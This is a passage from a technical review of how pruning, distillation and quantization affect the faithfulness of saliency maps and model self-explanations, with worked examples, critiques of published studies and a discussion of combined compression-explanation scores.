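Researchers test explanations against transparent models much less often than they plant the answer in the data, for example by adding a marker that gives away the class, or have people mark the relevant region. Dembinsky and colleagues count 119 publications that proposed evaluations against annotated or synthetic data, and only 12 that proposed checks against transparent models. Planting a clue in the data doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. Hedström and colleagues note that only perfect knowledge of the model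 gives a true answer key. A hand-built model can provide one for compression too, because a tester who knows every weight can work out the correct attribution before and after pruning.

### Comparing two different models

Most faithfulness tests were designed to compare explanation methods on a single network. Comparing a model before and after compression involves two networks, and infidelity, like some other scores, can change simply because the network changed.

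*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that equally correct explanations of different models can get different scores. Its example models have four inputs, all equal to 1. It uses a version of comprehensiveness that removes the features one at a time, highest-ranked first, and averages the drop in output over all the steps. For the model 0.2·x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ + 0.4·x₄, the correct ranking gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For the model 0.1·x₂ + 0.7·x₃ + 0.2·x₄, the correct ranking scores 0.90, because the output depends mostly on one feature. Pruning could easily raise a model's score in the same way.

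The way features combine matters even more. Edin and colleagues also compare two models, each with two pairs of inputs, one pair worth 0.7 of the output and the other 0.3. In the "or" model, either input in a pair is enough to produce that pair's share, while the "and" model needs both. The best possible comprehensiveness is 0.60 for the "or" model and 0.925 for the "and" model. A random ranking, averaged over all 24 orders in which the inputs can be removed, scores about 0.83 on the "and" model, well above the perfect ranking on the "or" model.

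The best achievable faithfulness score also varies between trained language models. Edin and colleagues tested twelve, some based on DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT. On short restaurant and business reviews, the best achievable score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first but poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared such scores across models without correcting for this difference.

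#### How output size changes infidelity

The fall in infidelity to a quarter when outputs and attributions halve follows directly from the formula. With f′ = f/2, gradients, Grad-CAM maps and Shapley values halve too, so Φ′ = Φ/2. For any perturbation I, the gap between the predicted and the actual drop in output is

I·Φ′ − (f′(x) − f′(x − I)) = ½ · [I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))].

Squaring and averaging gives

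INFD(Φ′, f′, x) = ¼ · INFD(Φ, f, x).

Multiplying a model's outputs by c multiplies infidelity by c². In the example f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), halving the outputs lowers the infidelity of the Shapley attribution from 0.167 to 0.042, although the explanation is no better. The features keep the same ranking, and the attributions before and after halving correlate perfectly. If f is the raw score of a class and the other classes' scores are halved too, the predicted class also stays the same.

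#### How confidence changes the other scores

Deletion and comprehensiveness scores usually rely on probabilities, which change whenever compression makes a network more or less confident. The table reuses the examples of the leaf with four patches and the film review with the word "superb". In one column, every probability is a fifth lower. In the other, the raw scores of a two-class network are halved, which moves every probability closer to 0.5.

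| Score | Original | Every probability cut by a fifth | Raw scores halved, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The features and their ranking are the same in every column, yet comprehensiveness gets worse in both cases of lost confidence. A drop in a compressed network's comprehensiveness may therefore come from lost confidence alone. The deletion score can move either way. With many classes, an uncertain network gives each class a low probability, so the deletion curve tends to be lower. With two classes, the two probabilities can't both be low after deletion, and the end of the curve rises.

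### Controls for a fair comparison

Output size is the easiest problem to correct. For infidelity, one can divide the score by the average squared change in output under the same perturbations:

scaled infidelity = INFD(Φ, f, x) / E[(f(x) − f(x − I))²].

Halving the outputs divides both the numerator and the denominator by four, so the score stays the same. An attribution of all zeros scores 1 on any model whose output changes at all, which gives a reference point for interpreting other scores. In the example with min(1, x₁ + x₂), the Shapley attribution scores 0.5 before and after the halving.

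Before running a test that uses probabilities, the developer can match the two networks' confidence by dividing all the compressed network's raw scores by one constant, a temperature like the one in distillation. This changes the network's confidence but not its predictions. The constant should make its average confidence equal to the original network's on the same images. In the last column of the table, a temperature of 0.5 restores the original figures exactly. Real compression may lower confidence more on some images than on others, and one constant can't correct that.

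Matching confidence doesn't correct for how many features a model uses or how it combines them. Edin and colleagues handle this by placing each score between the worst and best that any ranking could achieve on that model and input:

normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

The raw scores of 0.75 and 0.90 for the first two models' correct rankings both become 1. Real texts have too many possible rankings to try them all, so the search for the limits extends a few promising ones step by step. On a fast graphics processor, this took about a minute for a text of 100 words or word pieces and about ten minutes for 512. For a collection of news articles, the search had to follow 1,000 rankings at once instead of five.

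Normalization mostly affected comparisons between models. On the news articles, the rankings of models by comprehensiveness before and after normalization had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.90 for the rankings of explanation methods. A developer who only wants to choose an explanation method for one network can probably skip normalization.

Comparing the explanation with random attributions is a control that takes less compute. The developer scores many random rankings on each network and measures how far the real explanation's score is above their average. On the "and" model, this would show that 0.83 is no better than random. However, the margin over random isn't fully comparable between models. Random rankings average 0.625 on both weighted-sum models, and the perfect explanations score 0.125 and 0.275 higher. Dividing each margin by the largest one possible on that model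 gives 1 for both, but finding the largest margin requires the same search for the best ranking.

It also helps to combine tests that react differently to a change in the model. If deletion and comprehensiveness both improve after compression, neither kind of confidence loss in the table can explain the improvement. With two classes, a gain in confidence could still improve both scores, so it is still necessary to match the networks' confidence. A test with another replacement value and a randomization check on each network cover other sources of error.

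A difference that remains after these corrections can still have more than one cause. In Edin and colleagues' experiments, the best explanation method reached a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one film-review model and 0.44 on another. They suspect that the second model combines words in ways that current attribution methods don't assume. If a compressed network showed a similar drop, it would be sensible to try another explanation method before blaming the compression.

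## What compression does to faithfulness in image and language models

Researchers who measured faithfulness before and after compression have reported gains, losses and no change. Their experiments differ in the network, the kind and degree of compression, any further training, the explanation method and the faithfulness test, all of which can affect the result.

### Gains after pruning

Two papers from September 2025, by largely the same researchers, report that pruning can improve faithfulness. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* used a ResNet-18 and ImageNette, a ten-class set of ImageNet photos. The researchers trained the network, set its smallest weights to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values before training and trained it again. They repeated this cycle until 70% of the weights were zero. Accuracy ranged from 83.1% to 85.6% with no downward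 trend, compared with 84.2% for the original network.

ROAD tests faithfulness by filling in the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how fast accuracy falls. On this test, plain gradient maps scored better at most pruning levels than before pruning, and best at 20% sparsity. Integrated Gradients scores hardly changed up to 20% sparsity, improved beyond 30%, and were best between 50% and 70%.

The Integrated Gradients maps with the best scores were not the ones that looked best. The maps looked more focused on the object after pruning 10–30% of the weights, but background noise returned from 50%. This mismatch would make sense if the heavily pruned network relied more on the background, because a faithful map would then show the background too. The mixed visual patterns that the researchers found inside that network support this explanation.

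*Smaller is Better* tested traffic-sign classifiers at only 10–20% sparsity, so the compression ratio was at most 1.25. The researchers trained VGG-16 on American and on German signs, and ResNet-18 only on the American signs. They pruned some networks before training and others after, with and without another 50 rounds of training.

On the American signs, accuracy generally fell faster in the pruned networks as ROAD removed the top-ranked pixels. On the German signs, the accuracy curves for the original and pruned networks overlapped. Only the American results support the paper's conclusion that pruning consistently makes explanations more faithful.

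With VGG-16, the gains appeared on the dataset where pruning reduced accuracy more. On the American signs, accuracy fell from 97.6% to between 91.3% and 95.4%, depending on the pruning method. On the German signs, most pruned networks stayed within two points of the original's accuracy, and some exceeded it. The faster fall under ROAD could therefore mean that the pruned networks had become more fragile.

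Both papers compare the curves of different networks without a baseline in which random pixels are removed. Suppose that removing the top-ranked fifth of the pixels lowers accuracy from 84% to 70% in the original network and from 84% to 60% in the pruned one. If removing a random fifth lowers it to 75% and 65%, removing the top-ranked pixels lowers accuracy by 5 points more than removing random ones in both networks, so neither map is more faithful.

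The original ResNet-18 shows why the baseline matters. Its curve was almost flat, which the researchers take as a sign that its maps were unfaithful. But the filled-in images may still have contained enough evidence to recognize the sign, in which case even a perfect map would have scored badly.

### Tolerance up to a limit

Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues, in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, pruned networks that perform several tasks on the same photo, including labeling every pixel with the object it belongs to, estimating its distance from the camera, and estimating which way each surface faces. Grad-CAM needs a class score to explain, so they sorted the distances into five ranges and the surface directions into eight groups.

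Their faithfulness test, Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), splits the image into segments and removes them in order of average Grad-CAM value. After each removal, it divides the model's output by the output for the intact image. The score is the area above the resulting curve, so higher is better. In the earlier example of a leaf with four patches, the deletion area is 0.30 and the probability for the intact image is 0.9, so the IROF score is 1 − 0.30/0.9 ≈ 0.67. If every probability were a fifth lower, the deletion area would fall to 0.24 but the IROF score would stay at 0.67.

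This division keeps a uniform change in output size from affecting the test. Demetriou and colleagues could use it only for the labelling task. For distance and surface direction, they measured how far the output moved from its value for the intact image.

| Network and data | Pruning method | Highest sparsity tested | Where faithfulness began to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab, indoor scenes | Single weights (DiSparse) | 90% | Little change up to 90% |
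| SegNet variant, street scenes | Whole channels (Network Slimming) | 90% | About 90% for labelling, 75% for distance |
| SegNet variant, indoor scenes | Whole filters (HRank) | 93.75% | About 90% for labelling and surface direction, 75% for distance |

Demetriou and colleagues conclude that the overall risk is minimal because performance declines along with faithfulness beyond the limit, so nobody is likely to deploy such a network. That argument is reasonable for labelling, but for distance, the prediction error rose steeply with sparsity while faithfulness held until 75% sparsity. A network could therefore score well on faithfulness but estimate distance poorly, and a developer who checked only the explanations would miss the problem.

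The results don't show that removing single weights is safer than removing whole channels or filters. DiSparse ran only on DeepLab and the other two methods ran only on the SegNet variants, so the difference could come from the networks.

### When the map moves but stays faithful

In medical-imaging experiments published in September 2026, Khalid and colleagues measured preservation and faithfulness on the same networks. They pruned ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 in steps of 5 percentage points up to 95% sparsity, using chest X-rays and photos of skin lesions. Their pruning methods were removing the smallest weights, SNIP, random pruning, and GraSP, which is designed to keep the weights that let training signals flow through the pruned network. They ran every experiment with three random seeds and scored Grad-CAM maps on 500 test images per dataset.

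For preservation they used the IoU of the top 20% of pixels in the original and pruned networks' maps. For faithfulness they masked the highest-ranked regions in 20 steps and averaged the relative fall in the probability of the disease:

AOPC = (1/20) · Σₜ (p₀ − pₜ)/p₀,

where p₀ is the probability for the intact image and pₜ the probability after step t. Higher is better. Like IROF, this score doesn't change if every probability shrinks by the same factor.

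| Pruning method | Trained after pruning? | Preservation as sparsity rises | Faithfulness as sparsity rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Yes | Falls gradually | Fairly steady up to 95% |
| GraSP | Yes | Drops at once, then levels off | Fairly steady up to 95% |
| Smallest weights | No | Almost perfect at first, then collapses | Holds at first, then collapses |
| Random | No | Drops quickly and stays low | Close to zero soon after pruning begins |

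Under SNIP, the maps became less similar to the original network's but still marked regions that mattered to the pruned network. They would suit someone who needs faithfulness but not preservation.

Khalid and colleagues attribute the better results of SNIP and GraSP to their use of gradients, but the training after pruning could also be the cause. Training affects preservation too. A network pruned of its smallest weights starts as a copy of the trained original, so at 5% sparsity its maps can hardly differ from the original's. The SNIP and GraSP networks were each trained separately on the medical images. Part of GraSP's immediate drop may therefore come from the separate training, and would also appear in a second full-size network.

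The GraSP results also complicate Khalid and colleagues' explanation that the collapse happens because Grad-CAM loses its gradients. At 95% sparsity on the X-rays, 76% of the gradients in the GraSP version of ResNet-50 were below 0.0001, compared with 29% in the original. In DenseNet-121 the share was 93%, up from 66%. Yet faithfulness stayed fairly steady, which is further evidence that tiny gradients don't spoil a map by themselves.

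The test could overrate a badly damaged network because Khalid and colleagues left out cases in which the network gave the disease a probability below 1%. Heavy pruning can push more images under that limit, so the average then covers only images on which the network is still fairly confident. Scoring only images that pass the limit both before and after pruning would avoid this.

The networks generally lost accuracy earlier and more severely on rare diseases than on common ones, but the explanation scores did not follow this pattern. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a pruned network can still recognize a rare disease.

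### An early result on distillation

Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024) compared explanations from teacher and student models in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, which they believed was the first thorough comparison of this kind. They distilled a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights into a MobileNetV3-small with 2.5 million, using photos in 50 classes. They trained five students at each of five settings, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training objective coming from the teacher. The teacher's accuracy was 81.5%. The students' average accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 84.4% across the settings and was highest when they learned only from the teacher.

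They scored maps from Grad-CAM and three of its variants on two measures of faithfulness and two of localization. Among the students, those trained without a teacher scored best. Those trained on a mixture of true labels and teacher outputs tended to score worst, especially on localization.

Wilfling and colleagues compared students of the same architecture and size, trained with and without a teacher. This control, which many compression studies lack, let them separate the effect of distillation from the effect of using a small network. Their results suggest that distillation itself did some harm, even where it raised accuracy.

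The comparison with the teacher is less clear. The teacher beat the students on one faithfulness measure and both localization measures, but did very poorly on the other faithfulness measure. Wilfling and colleagues had prepared the students for a test that removes pixels by training them on photos with randomly blacked-out rectangles. The teacher was a ready-made network without this training, so its poor score may be due to unfamiliar inputs.

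It is also unclear how much the teacher contributed in the mixed settings. Wilfling and colleagues used a temperature of 50, and their published formula omits the usual factor T². Without it, the teacher's influence on the student's weights would be roughly 2,500 times weaker, and the mixed students would have learned almost entirely from the true labels. They should then have scored about the same as the students without a teacher, but they scored worse. The software may have included the factor, or the difference may have come from something else, such as chance. In later experiments by Czufarow and Babin, weighting the teacher most heavily did the most harm, so the two studies disagree about which setting to avoid.

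### Language models with fewer attention layers

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, from June 2026, covers five language models with 4 to 8 billion weights and eight datasets. The researchers ranked each model's attention layers from the one that changed its input least to the one that changed it most. They then removed the layers in that order, one at a time and without retraining, until 16 of the 32 or 36 were gone. For 200 texts per dataset, they scored LIME and SHAP attributions by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaging over the top 10% to 50% of the words and over three random seeds.

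By the paper's count, faithfulness got worse in all 16 combinations of dataset and explanation method for Mistral 7B and for both Qwen-3 models, in 11 of 16 for Llama-2, and in 8 of 16 for Llama-3. These totals don't show when the decline began, so the next table uses the published LIME scores to count the datasets, out of eight, on which comprehensiveness was lower than in the original model.

| Model | 8 layers removed | 16 layers removed |
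|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4 | 6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3 | 4 |

With eight layers removed, most accuracy losses were below 6 points, and only Qwen-3 4B had lower comprehensiveness throughout. Comprehensiveness fell consistently in Mistral and the larger Qwen-3 only after more layers were removed, when accuracy had also dropped sharply on many tasks. Mistral's accuracy on yes/no questions, for example, fell from 83.6% to 50.1%, which is no better than guessing.

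Some of the fall in comprehensiveness seems to reflect the model's lower confidence in its predictions. On a set of difficult science questions, removing 16 layers from Mistral lowered comprehensiveness from 0.278 to 0.148, which is worse, and sufficiency from 0.141 to 0.091, which is better. If the attributions had only become less accurate, sufficiency should have risen. Both scores would fall if every probability shrank by the same proportion.

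The yes/no questions provide stronger evidence of harm. Removing 12 layers from Qwen-3 8B lowered comprehensiveness from 0.603 to 0.410 and raised sufficiency from 0.211 to 0.387. Both changes are for the worse, and a proportional cut in the probabilities cannot produce both. Accuracy fell much less, from 86.6% to 81.1%.

Comprehensiveness also fluctuated far more than accuracy in some models, as two cases show.

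| Attention layers removed | Qwen-3 4B, sentiment of tweets: accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Llama-3 8B, yes/no questions: accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.180 | 0.821 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.269 | 0.820 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.587 | 0.225 | 0.822 | 0.342 |
| 8 | 0.644 | 0.083 | 0.823 | 0.336 |
| 12 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.800 | 0.333 |
| 16 | 0.608 | 0.071 | 0.807 | 0.373 |

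Removing one layer from Llama-3 seems to ruin its explanations, but removing three more restores most of the lost score. The layer removed first is still missing from the smaller model, so the information in it can't have been essential. A developer who tested only the first removal would have reached the wrong conclusion about pruning this model.

The paper links such fluctuations to short answers. A label such as "positive" is only one or two tokens, the word pieces a language model reads and writes, so a small disturbance can change its probability considerably. Longer answers average the disturbance over more tokens. On the sentiment datasets, faithfulness fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not in 24 of 30 combinations, compared with none of 30 on the multiple-choice questions.

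Human judgement would not have revealed the decline. Four people marked the relevant words in a small sample of texts, and the attributions agreed with their choices only slightly less as the researchers removed layers. The words ranked highest for a pruned model can look as sensible as before while having less influence on its answer.

### Quantized models that explain themselves

Rabbi and colleagues found that their image classifiers' Grad-CAM deletion and insertion results stayed mostly stable after quantization. Wang and colleagues studied how quantization affects self-explanations, which the quantized model writes itself. They tested Llama3 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, each at full precision and in several 4-bit and 8-bit versions made with GPTQ, AWQ or bitsandbytes integer rounding. The tasks came from five datasets, including news articles,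 film reviews and medical claims.

On average, explanation quality fell by up to 4.4%, faithfulness by up to 3.9%, and ratings by 48 people by up to 8.5%. Each figure is the average decline for the measure or type of explanation that fell most, so an individual model can lose much more.

#### Two tests for written explanations

The biasing features test adds a misleading hint to the prompt, such as a set of worked examples in which the correct answer is always A. If the model then answers A because of this pattern but its explanation gives other reasons, the explanation is unfaithful. The score is the percentage of explanations that pass.

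This test can show that an explanation is unfaithful only if the hint influences the answer. A model may therefore score high because it resists hints. Quantization could lower its score by making it easier to sway, even if it is no more likely than before to omit the hint when the hint influences its answer.

CC-SHAP, which needs no hint, uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions by cosine similarity. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. Suppose two words contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the answer but 0.2 and 0.8 to the explanation. The score is then (0.16 + 0.16)/0.68 ≈ 0.47, which is a poor match.

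A close match shows that the answer and the explanation depend on the same words, but the explanation's claims about those words may still be false. For example, a model could rely on "not" for both and still misdescribe the word's effect.

For counterfactuals, Wang and colleagues gave the rewritten text back to the model and checked whether its answer changed to the intended one. Faithfulness measured this way fell by only 1.5% on average.

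#### What the averages hide

The two tests can give opposite results for the same model. The table shows results for three models on a task about the logical relation between two sentences.

| Model | Quantized version | Biasing features, before and after | CC-SHAP, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4-bit integer | 95.6% → 95.4% | 0.876 → 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4-bit GPTQ | 90.0% → 41.8% | 0.819 → 0.895 |
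| Llama3-70B | 4-bit integer | 87.0% → 83.4% | 0.741 → 0.278 |

The 14-billion-parameter model's scores on biasing features fell similarly in two other datasets, from 94.3% to 49.4% and from 88.8% to 30.6%. The usual quality measures did not reveal the problem. An automated check for errors in the explanations for the sentence-pair task averaged −0.25 both before and after quantization. The 8-bit GPTQ version passed the test 92.0% of the time, so the problem was specific to one version.

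The 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B also has a large effect on the overall average. Wang and colleagues report a mean decline of 3.4 points on biasing features across 28 quantized models and three datasets. This one version lost about half its score or more on every dataset and accounts for just over half of the mean decline. Without it, the mean decline would be about 1.6 points, so the typical loss for most of these models was smaller than the reported average suggests.

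Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger models keep their explanations more faithful. Their biasing-features scores support this, falling by an average of 1.3 points for the three largest models and 5.5 for the three smallest. The CC-SHAP scores show the reverse, with an average decline of 0.085 for the three largest and 0.012 for the three smallest. This is partly because some small models already scored low before quantization, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which scored only 0.039 on a set of common-sense questions. But Llama3-70B's score also fell more than Llama3-8B's on the sentence-pair task, where both had started at about 0.74.

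When faithfulness is critical, they recommend a larger quantized model over a smaller one at full precision. This is not always possible, because the larger model may still need more memory. At 4 bits, the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take about 36 GB, while those of a 7-billion-parameter model take 28 GB even at 32 bits.

#### People and automated judges

The 48 participants were native English speakers who didn't necessarily have any expertise in explanations. Each rated 15 explanations of answers about sentence pairs, scoring trustworthiness and coherence from 1 to 5. The explanations came from three sizes of Qwen2.5, and participants generally rated those from the full-precision versions higher. The ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, since participants couldn't see what had driven the model's answer.

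Wang and colleagues then had other language models rate the same explanations. These automated judges largely agreed with one another, but their agreement with the human ratings was weak or negative, and never statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the differences caused by quantization were too subtle. For counterfactuals, the full-precision and quantized versions differed by only 1.3%, so the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length.

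That would also explain why the judges agreed with one another, since similar language models may favour the same surface features. Noise in the human ratings could also have contributed, because small differences are hard to detect when as few as two people rate the explanations. Either way, a developer can't use agreement among automated judges as evidence that the judges are right about quantization.

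### Why the findings conflict

Five differences between the studies could explain why their results differ: training after compression, the degree of compression, the explanation method, the faithfulness test, and changes in confidence. All the pruning studies varied the degree of compression. The table shows which of the other four each study controlled.

| Study | Separated compression from training? | Compared explanation methods? | Used different faithfulness tests? | Allowed for changes in output size or confidence? |
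|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Smaller is Better* | Partly, with and without further training | Yes | No | No |
| Demetriou and colleagues | No | No | No | For labelling only |
| Khalid and colleagues | No | No | No | For proportional changes |
| Wilfling and colleagues | Yes, with students trained without a teacher | Variants of Grad-CAM | Yes | No |
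| *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* | Yes, no retraining | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, no retraining | Two kinds of self-explanation | Yes | No |

Training after pruning plausibly explains why faithfulness holds steady in some networks at high sparsity and collapses in others. In the medical images, only the networks trained after pruning kept their scores at 95% sparsity. Such training can't explain the gains at low sparsity, though, because pruned VGG-16 networks beat the original under ROAD on the American traffic signs both with and without it. Settling the question at high sparsity would require retraining a network after removing its smallest weights and giving the full-size original the same extra training.

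Some of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the degree of compression, since faithfulness can improve at 20% sparsity and still collapse at 95%. But sparsity figures don't transfer well from one network to another. Accuracy is a better guide for the pruned image classifiers, because none of these studies found that faithfulness collapsed while such a network still performed well. In the language models, faithfulness could fall without a clear drop in accuracy or explanation quality. The 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B would have passed a check of explanation quality, and the comprehensiveness of Qwen-3 4B on tweets fell by more than half while accuracy barely changed.

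The choice of explanation method alone can change a conclusion. At 20% sparsity on ImageNette, gradient maps showed an improvement and Integrated Gradients showed no change. Khalid et al. and Demetriou et al. used only Grad-CAM or adaptations of it, so their limits of 90% or 95% may not hold for LIME or SHAP.

The choice of faithfulness test matters just as much. Wilfling and colleagues' teacher model ranked well on one measure and badly on another, and the two tests for self-explanations disagreed about Qwen2.5-14B. The evidence that pruning improves faithfulness comes only from ROAD, because the other score in the ImageNette experiment summarizes the same curve. Removing the least relevant pixels first would be a useful second test. If the pruned networks are merely more fragile, their accuracy should fall faster in this test too, but if their maps are better, it should fall more slowly.

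Changes in confidence are the hardest factor to rule out. IROF and Khalid and colleagues' AOPC divide by the original output, which corrects only for proportional changes. Confidence also affects ROAD, which counts correct answers, because a less confident network changes its answers after a smaller disturbance. Edin and colleagues recommend scaling scores between the best and worst possible for each model, but none of the studies did this. Such scaling takes a lot of computation for language models, but for the pruned image networks, a curve for random removal would be enough to show how much of the gain comes from the maps.

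## Single scores that combine explanation quality with compactness

Compression software can produce twenty versions of a network, each with its own size, accuracy and explanation scores. Different versions are often best on different measures. A combined score reduces these measures to one number, so a developer can rank the versions and pick one. Few published scores combine explanation quality with model size, and some that seem to do so leave one of the two out.

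### Xpression

Arazo, Stoev and colleagues proposed Xpression in 2024 to evaluate compression and explanation quality together. It combines a measure of efficiency with the compressed model's infidelity relative to the original model's. Infidelity measures explanation quality and is lower when an attribution predicts changes in output more accurately. Xpression is meant to help developers compress a network while limiting its infidelity.

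Arazo and colleagues tested Xpression on several network architectures after distillation, quantization and pruning, and they describe it as effective. The full chapter is behind a paywall, and the free abstract gives neither the formula nor any figures, so readers without access can't tell how much extra infidelity a given gain in compactness offsets in the score.

Whatever formula a combined score uses, infidelity is easier to interpret when it is compared with the original model's. A compressed model's infidelity of 0.2 means little by itself, because the value depends on the size of the network's outputs and on the perturbations. If the original model scored 0.1 under the same perturbations, the increase is at least a reason to look for a problem.

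But similar infidelity doesn't mean similar explanations. The gradients of the earlier models f = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ and g = x₁ predict every change in their outputs exactly, so both models have an infidelity of 0, although their attributions differ. Comparing infidelity before and after compression only shows how faithful the explanations are to each model. A developer who needs compression to preserve the explanations has to measure that separately.

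Comparing infidelity before and after compression does not separate changes in the explanation from changes in the model, because infidelity can also fall when the compressed model has smaller outputs or computes a simpler function. A combined score that does not correct for this would count the same simplification twice, once as a smaller model and once as a better explanation.

The choice of efficiency measure also matters. A count of weights misses quantization altogether, and reducing storage doesn't always increase speed. Bytes, operations and time per image are all reasonable measures, but they can rank the same three networks in three different orders.

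To compare a new result with the published ones, a developer would need to get the explanation method, the perturbations, any correction for output size and the exact efficiency measure from the full chapter.

There is little sign of follow-up so far. Xpression came out of MANOLO, an EU-funded project that develops software for running AI on a mix of data centres and small devices. The project's page on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, is titled *Trustworthy Efficient AI for Cloud-Edge Computing*. Xpression is the only title in its publication list about compression and explanations together. The project report on CORDIS for January 2024 to June 2025 mentions work on explainability and on combining several compression techniques, but doesn't name Xpression.

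### PE-score

Pachon, Renza and Ballesteros (2023), in *Is My Pruned Model Trustworthy?*, deliberately left the amount of pruning out of their PE-score. They consider a pruned model reliable only if it keeps the original's accuracy and classifies images by the same pixels. The score therefore compares the two models' class activation maps, a family of heat maps that includes Grad-CAM. It uses SSIM to compare the overall pattern and IoU to measure the overlap, and adds the variance of the network's confidence in the class.

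The calculation starts with a score for each test image. Pachon and colleagues average these scores within each class and then combine the class averages:

PE = Σₖ wₖ · PEₖ,

where PEₖ is the average for class k and wₖ is the weight of that class in the dataset. If the weight is the class's share of the images, the result is simply the average over all images, and a rare class hardly affects it. Suppose a rare disease makes up 5% of the images and its maps average 0.40 after pruning, while the rest average 0.90. The overall score is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.875. Anyone concerned about the rare disease should look at the class averages instead.

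Pachon and colleagues measured the PE-score on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, using several kinds of class activation map. The score fell as they pruned more of the network. With one kind of map, Grad-CAM++, it stayed above 0.87 up to a pruning rate of 50%, where the network had lost less than 1% of its accuracy. At a pruning rate of 96%, the score was around 0.81 and accuracy was about 10% lower.

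That is a narrow range for such different networks, possibly because even maps from poorly matched networks score fairly high, for instance when both highlight the centre of the picture. The PE-score of two separately trained, unpruned networks would show how much of the 0.81 reflects real preservation.

The score also depends on which method produces the maps. For the same pruned model, Grad-CAM++ gave the highest scores and Grad-CAM the lowest. Grad-CAM++ may score higher only because its maps vary less from one network to another, so this result doesn't show that it is the better choice. In the X-ray experiments, for example, XRAI's maps stayed too similar even after random weights replaced the learned ones. A method with that weakness could give a high PE-score for almost any pair of networks.

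The developer considers the amount of pruning when choosing a version. Pachon and colleagues recommend pruning at several rates, giving each version the same further training, and recording its accuracy and PE-score. If both fall steadily as the rate rises, the developer chooses the rate at which accuracy has dropped by 1%, or by whatever amount the application allows. If accuracy goes up and down while the PE-score falls, the developer has to inspect the maps and choose the highest rate at which they still look very similar to the original model's.

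The decision rests on accuracy in one case and on visual inspection in the other, not on a PE-score threshold. The score works more like a warning that the maps need checking. It measures only whether pruning preserved the maps, so a pruned network that ignores one of two identical spots would lose points even if its map accurately showed this.

### Semantic Retention Compression Rate

In *Semantic Retention and Extreme Compression in LLMs*, Laborde, Cousseau and colleagues (2025) use a score for language models that includes compression but not explanations. They wanted to find the best mix of pruning and quantization, and they do not cite Xpression.

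They begin with a "theoretical compression rate", the share of the original's bits that compression removes:

TCr = 1 − (q/16) · (1 − p),

where q is the number of bits per weight, p is the sparsity as a fraction, and the original has 16 bits per weight. With a quarter of the weights pruned and 4 bits for the rest, TCr is 1 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.8125. The compression ratio is 1/(1 − TCr), or about 5.3. An unpruned model at 3 bits per weight has the same ratio.

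The other ingredient, semantic retention, is the compressed model's total score on a set of benchmarks divided by the original's:

Sr = (sum of the compressed model's scores) / (sum of the original's scores).

The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from 14 academic fields), BBH (23 difficult reasoning tasks) and MATH (competition problems). The term "semantic" overstates what Sr measures, which is how many questions the model still answers correctly, not whether its answers keep their meaning.

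The Semantic Retention Compression Rate (SrCr) for a model that is both pruned and quantized is

SrCr = (log₂(16/q) / 4) · √p · Sr.

For Mistral 7B with 25% sparsity and 4 bits, the first two factors are both 0.5. The average benchmark score fell from 33.7 to 30.2, so Sr is 0.896 and SrCr is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.896 ≈ 0.22. Laborde and colleagues found that this combination of sparsity and bit width gave the best SrCr for both models they tested.

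| Version | Theoretical compression ratio | LLaMA 8B, average score | LLaMA 8B, Sr | Mistral 7B, average score | Mistral 7B, Sr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 1 | 38.5 | 1 | 33.7 | 1 |
| 4 bits | 4 | 28.5 | 0.74 | 31.5 | 0.93 |
| 3 bits | 5.3 | 23.1 | 0.60 | 24.2 | 0.72 |
| 25% pruned, 4 bits | 5.3 | 31.5 | 0.82 | 30.2 | 0.90 |

At the same theoretical ratio, the pruned 4-bit models kept about 20 percentage points more of the original's performance than the 3-bit models did. Laborde and colleagues call this a 20% increase, but relative to the 3-bit models' scores, the gain was 36% for LLaMA and 25% for Mistral.

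The theoretical ratio leaves out the storage needed to record which weights are zero. Laborde and colleagues note that scattered pruning needs one bit per weight for this record. The winning version would then take 0.75 × 4 + 1 = 4 bits per weight, the same as the unpruned 4-bit model, so pruning would save no storage. For Mistral, the pruned model also performed slightly worse than the unpruned one.

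Regular pruning patterns take fewer bits to record. If pruning removes exactly two of every eight neighbouring weights, there are 28 possible choices, and recording one takes log₂(28)/8 ≈ 0.6 bits per weight. The total is then 3.6 bits per weight, which is less than 4 bits but a smaller saving than the theoretical rate suggests.

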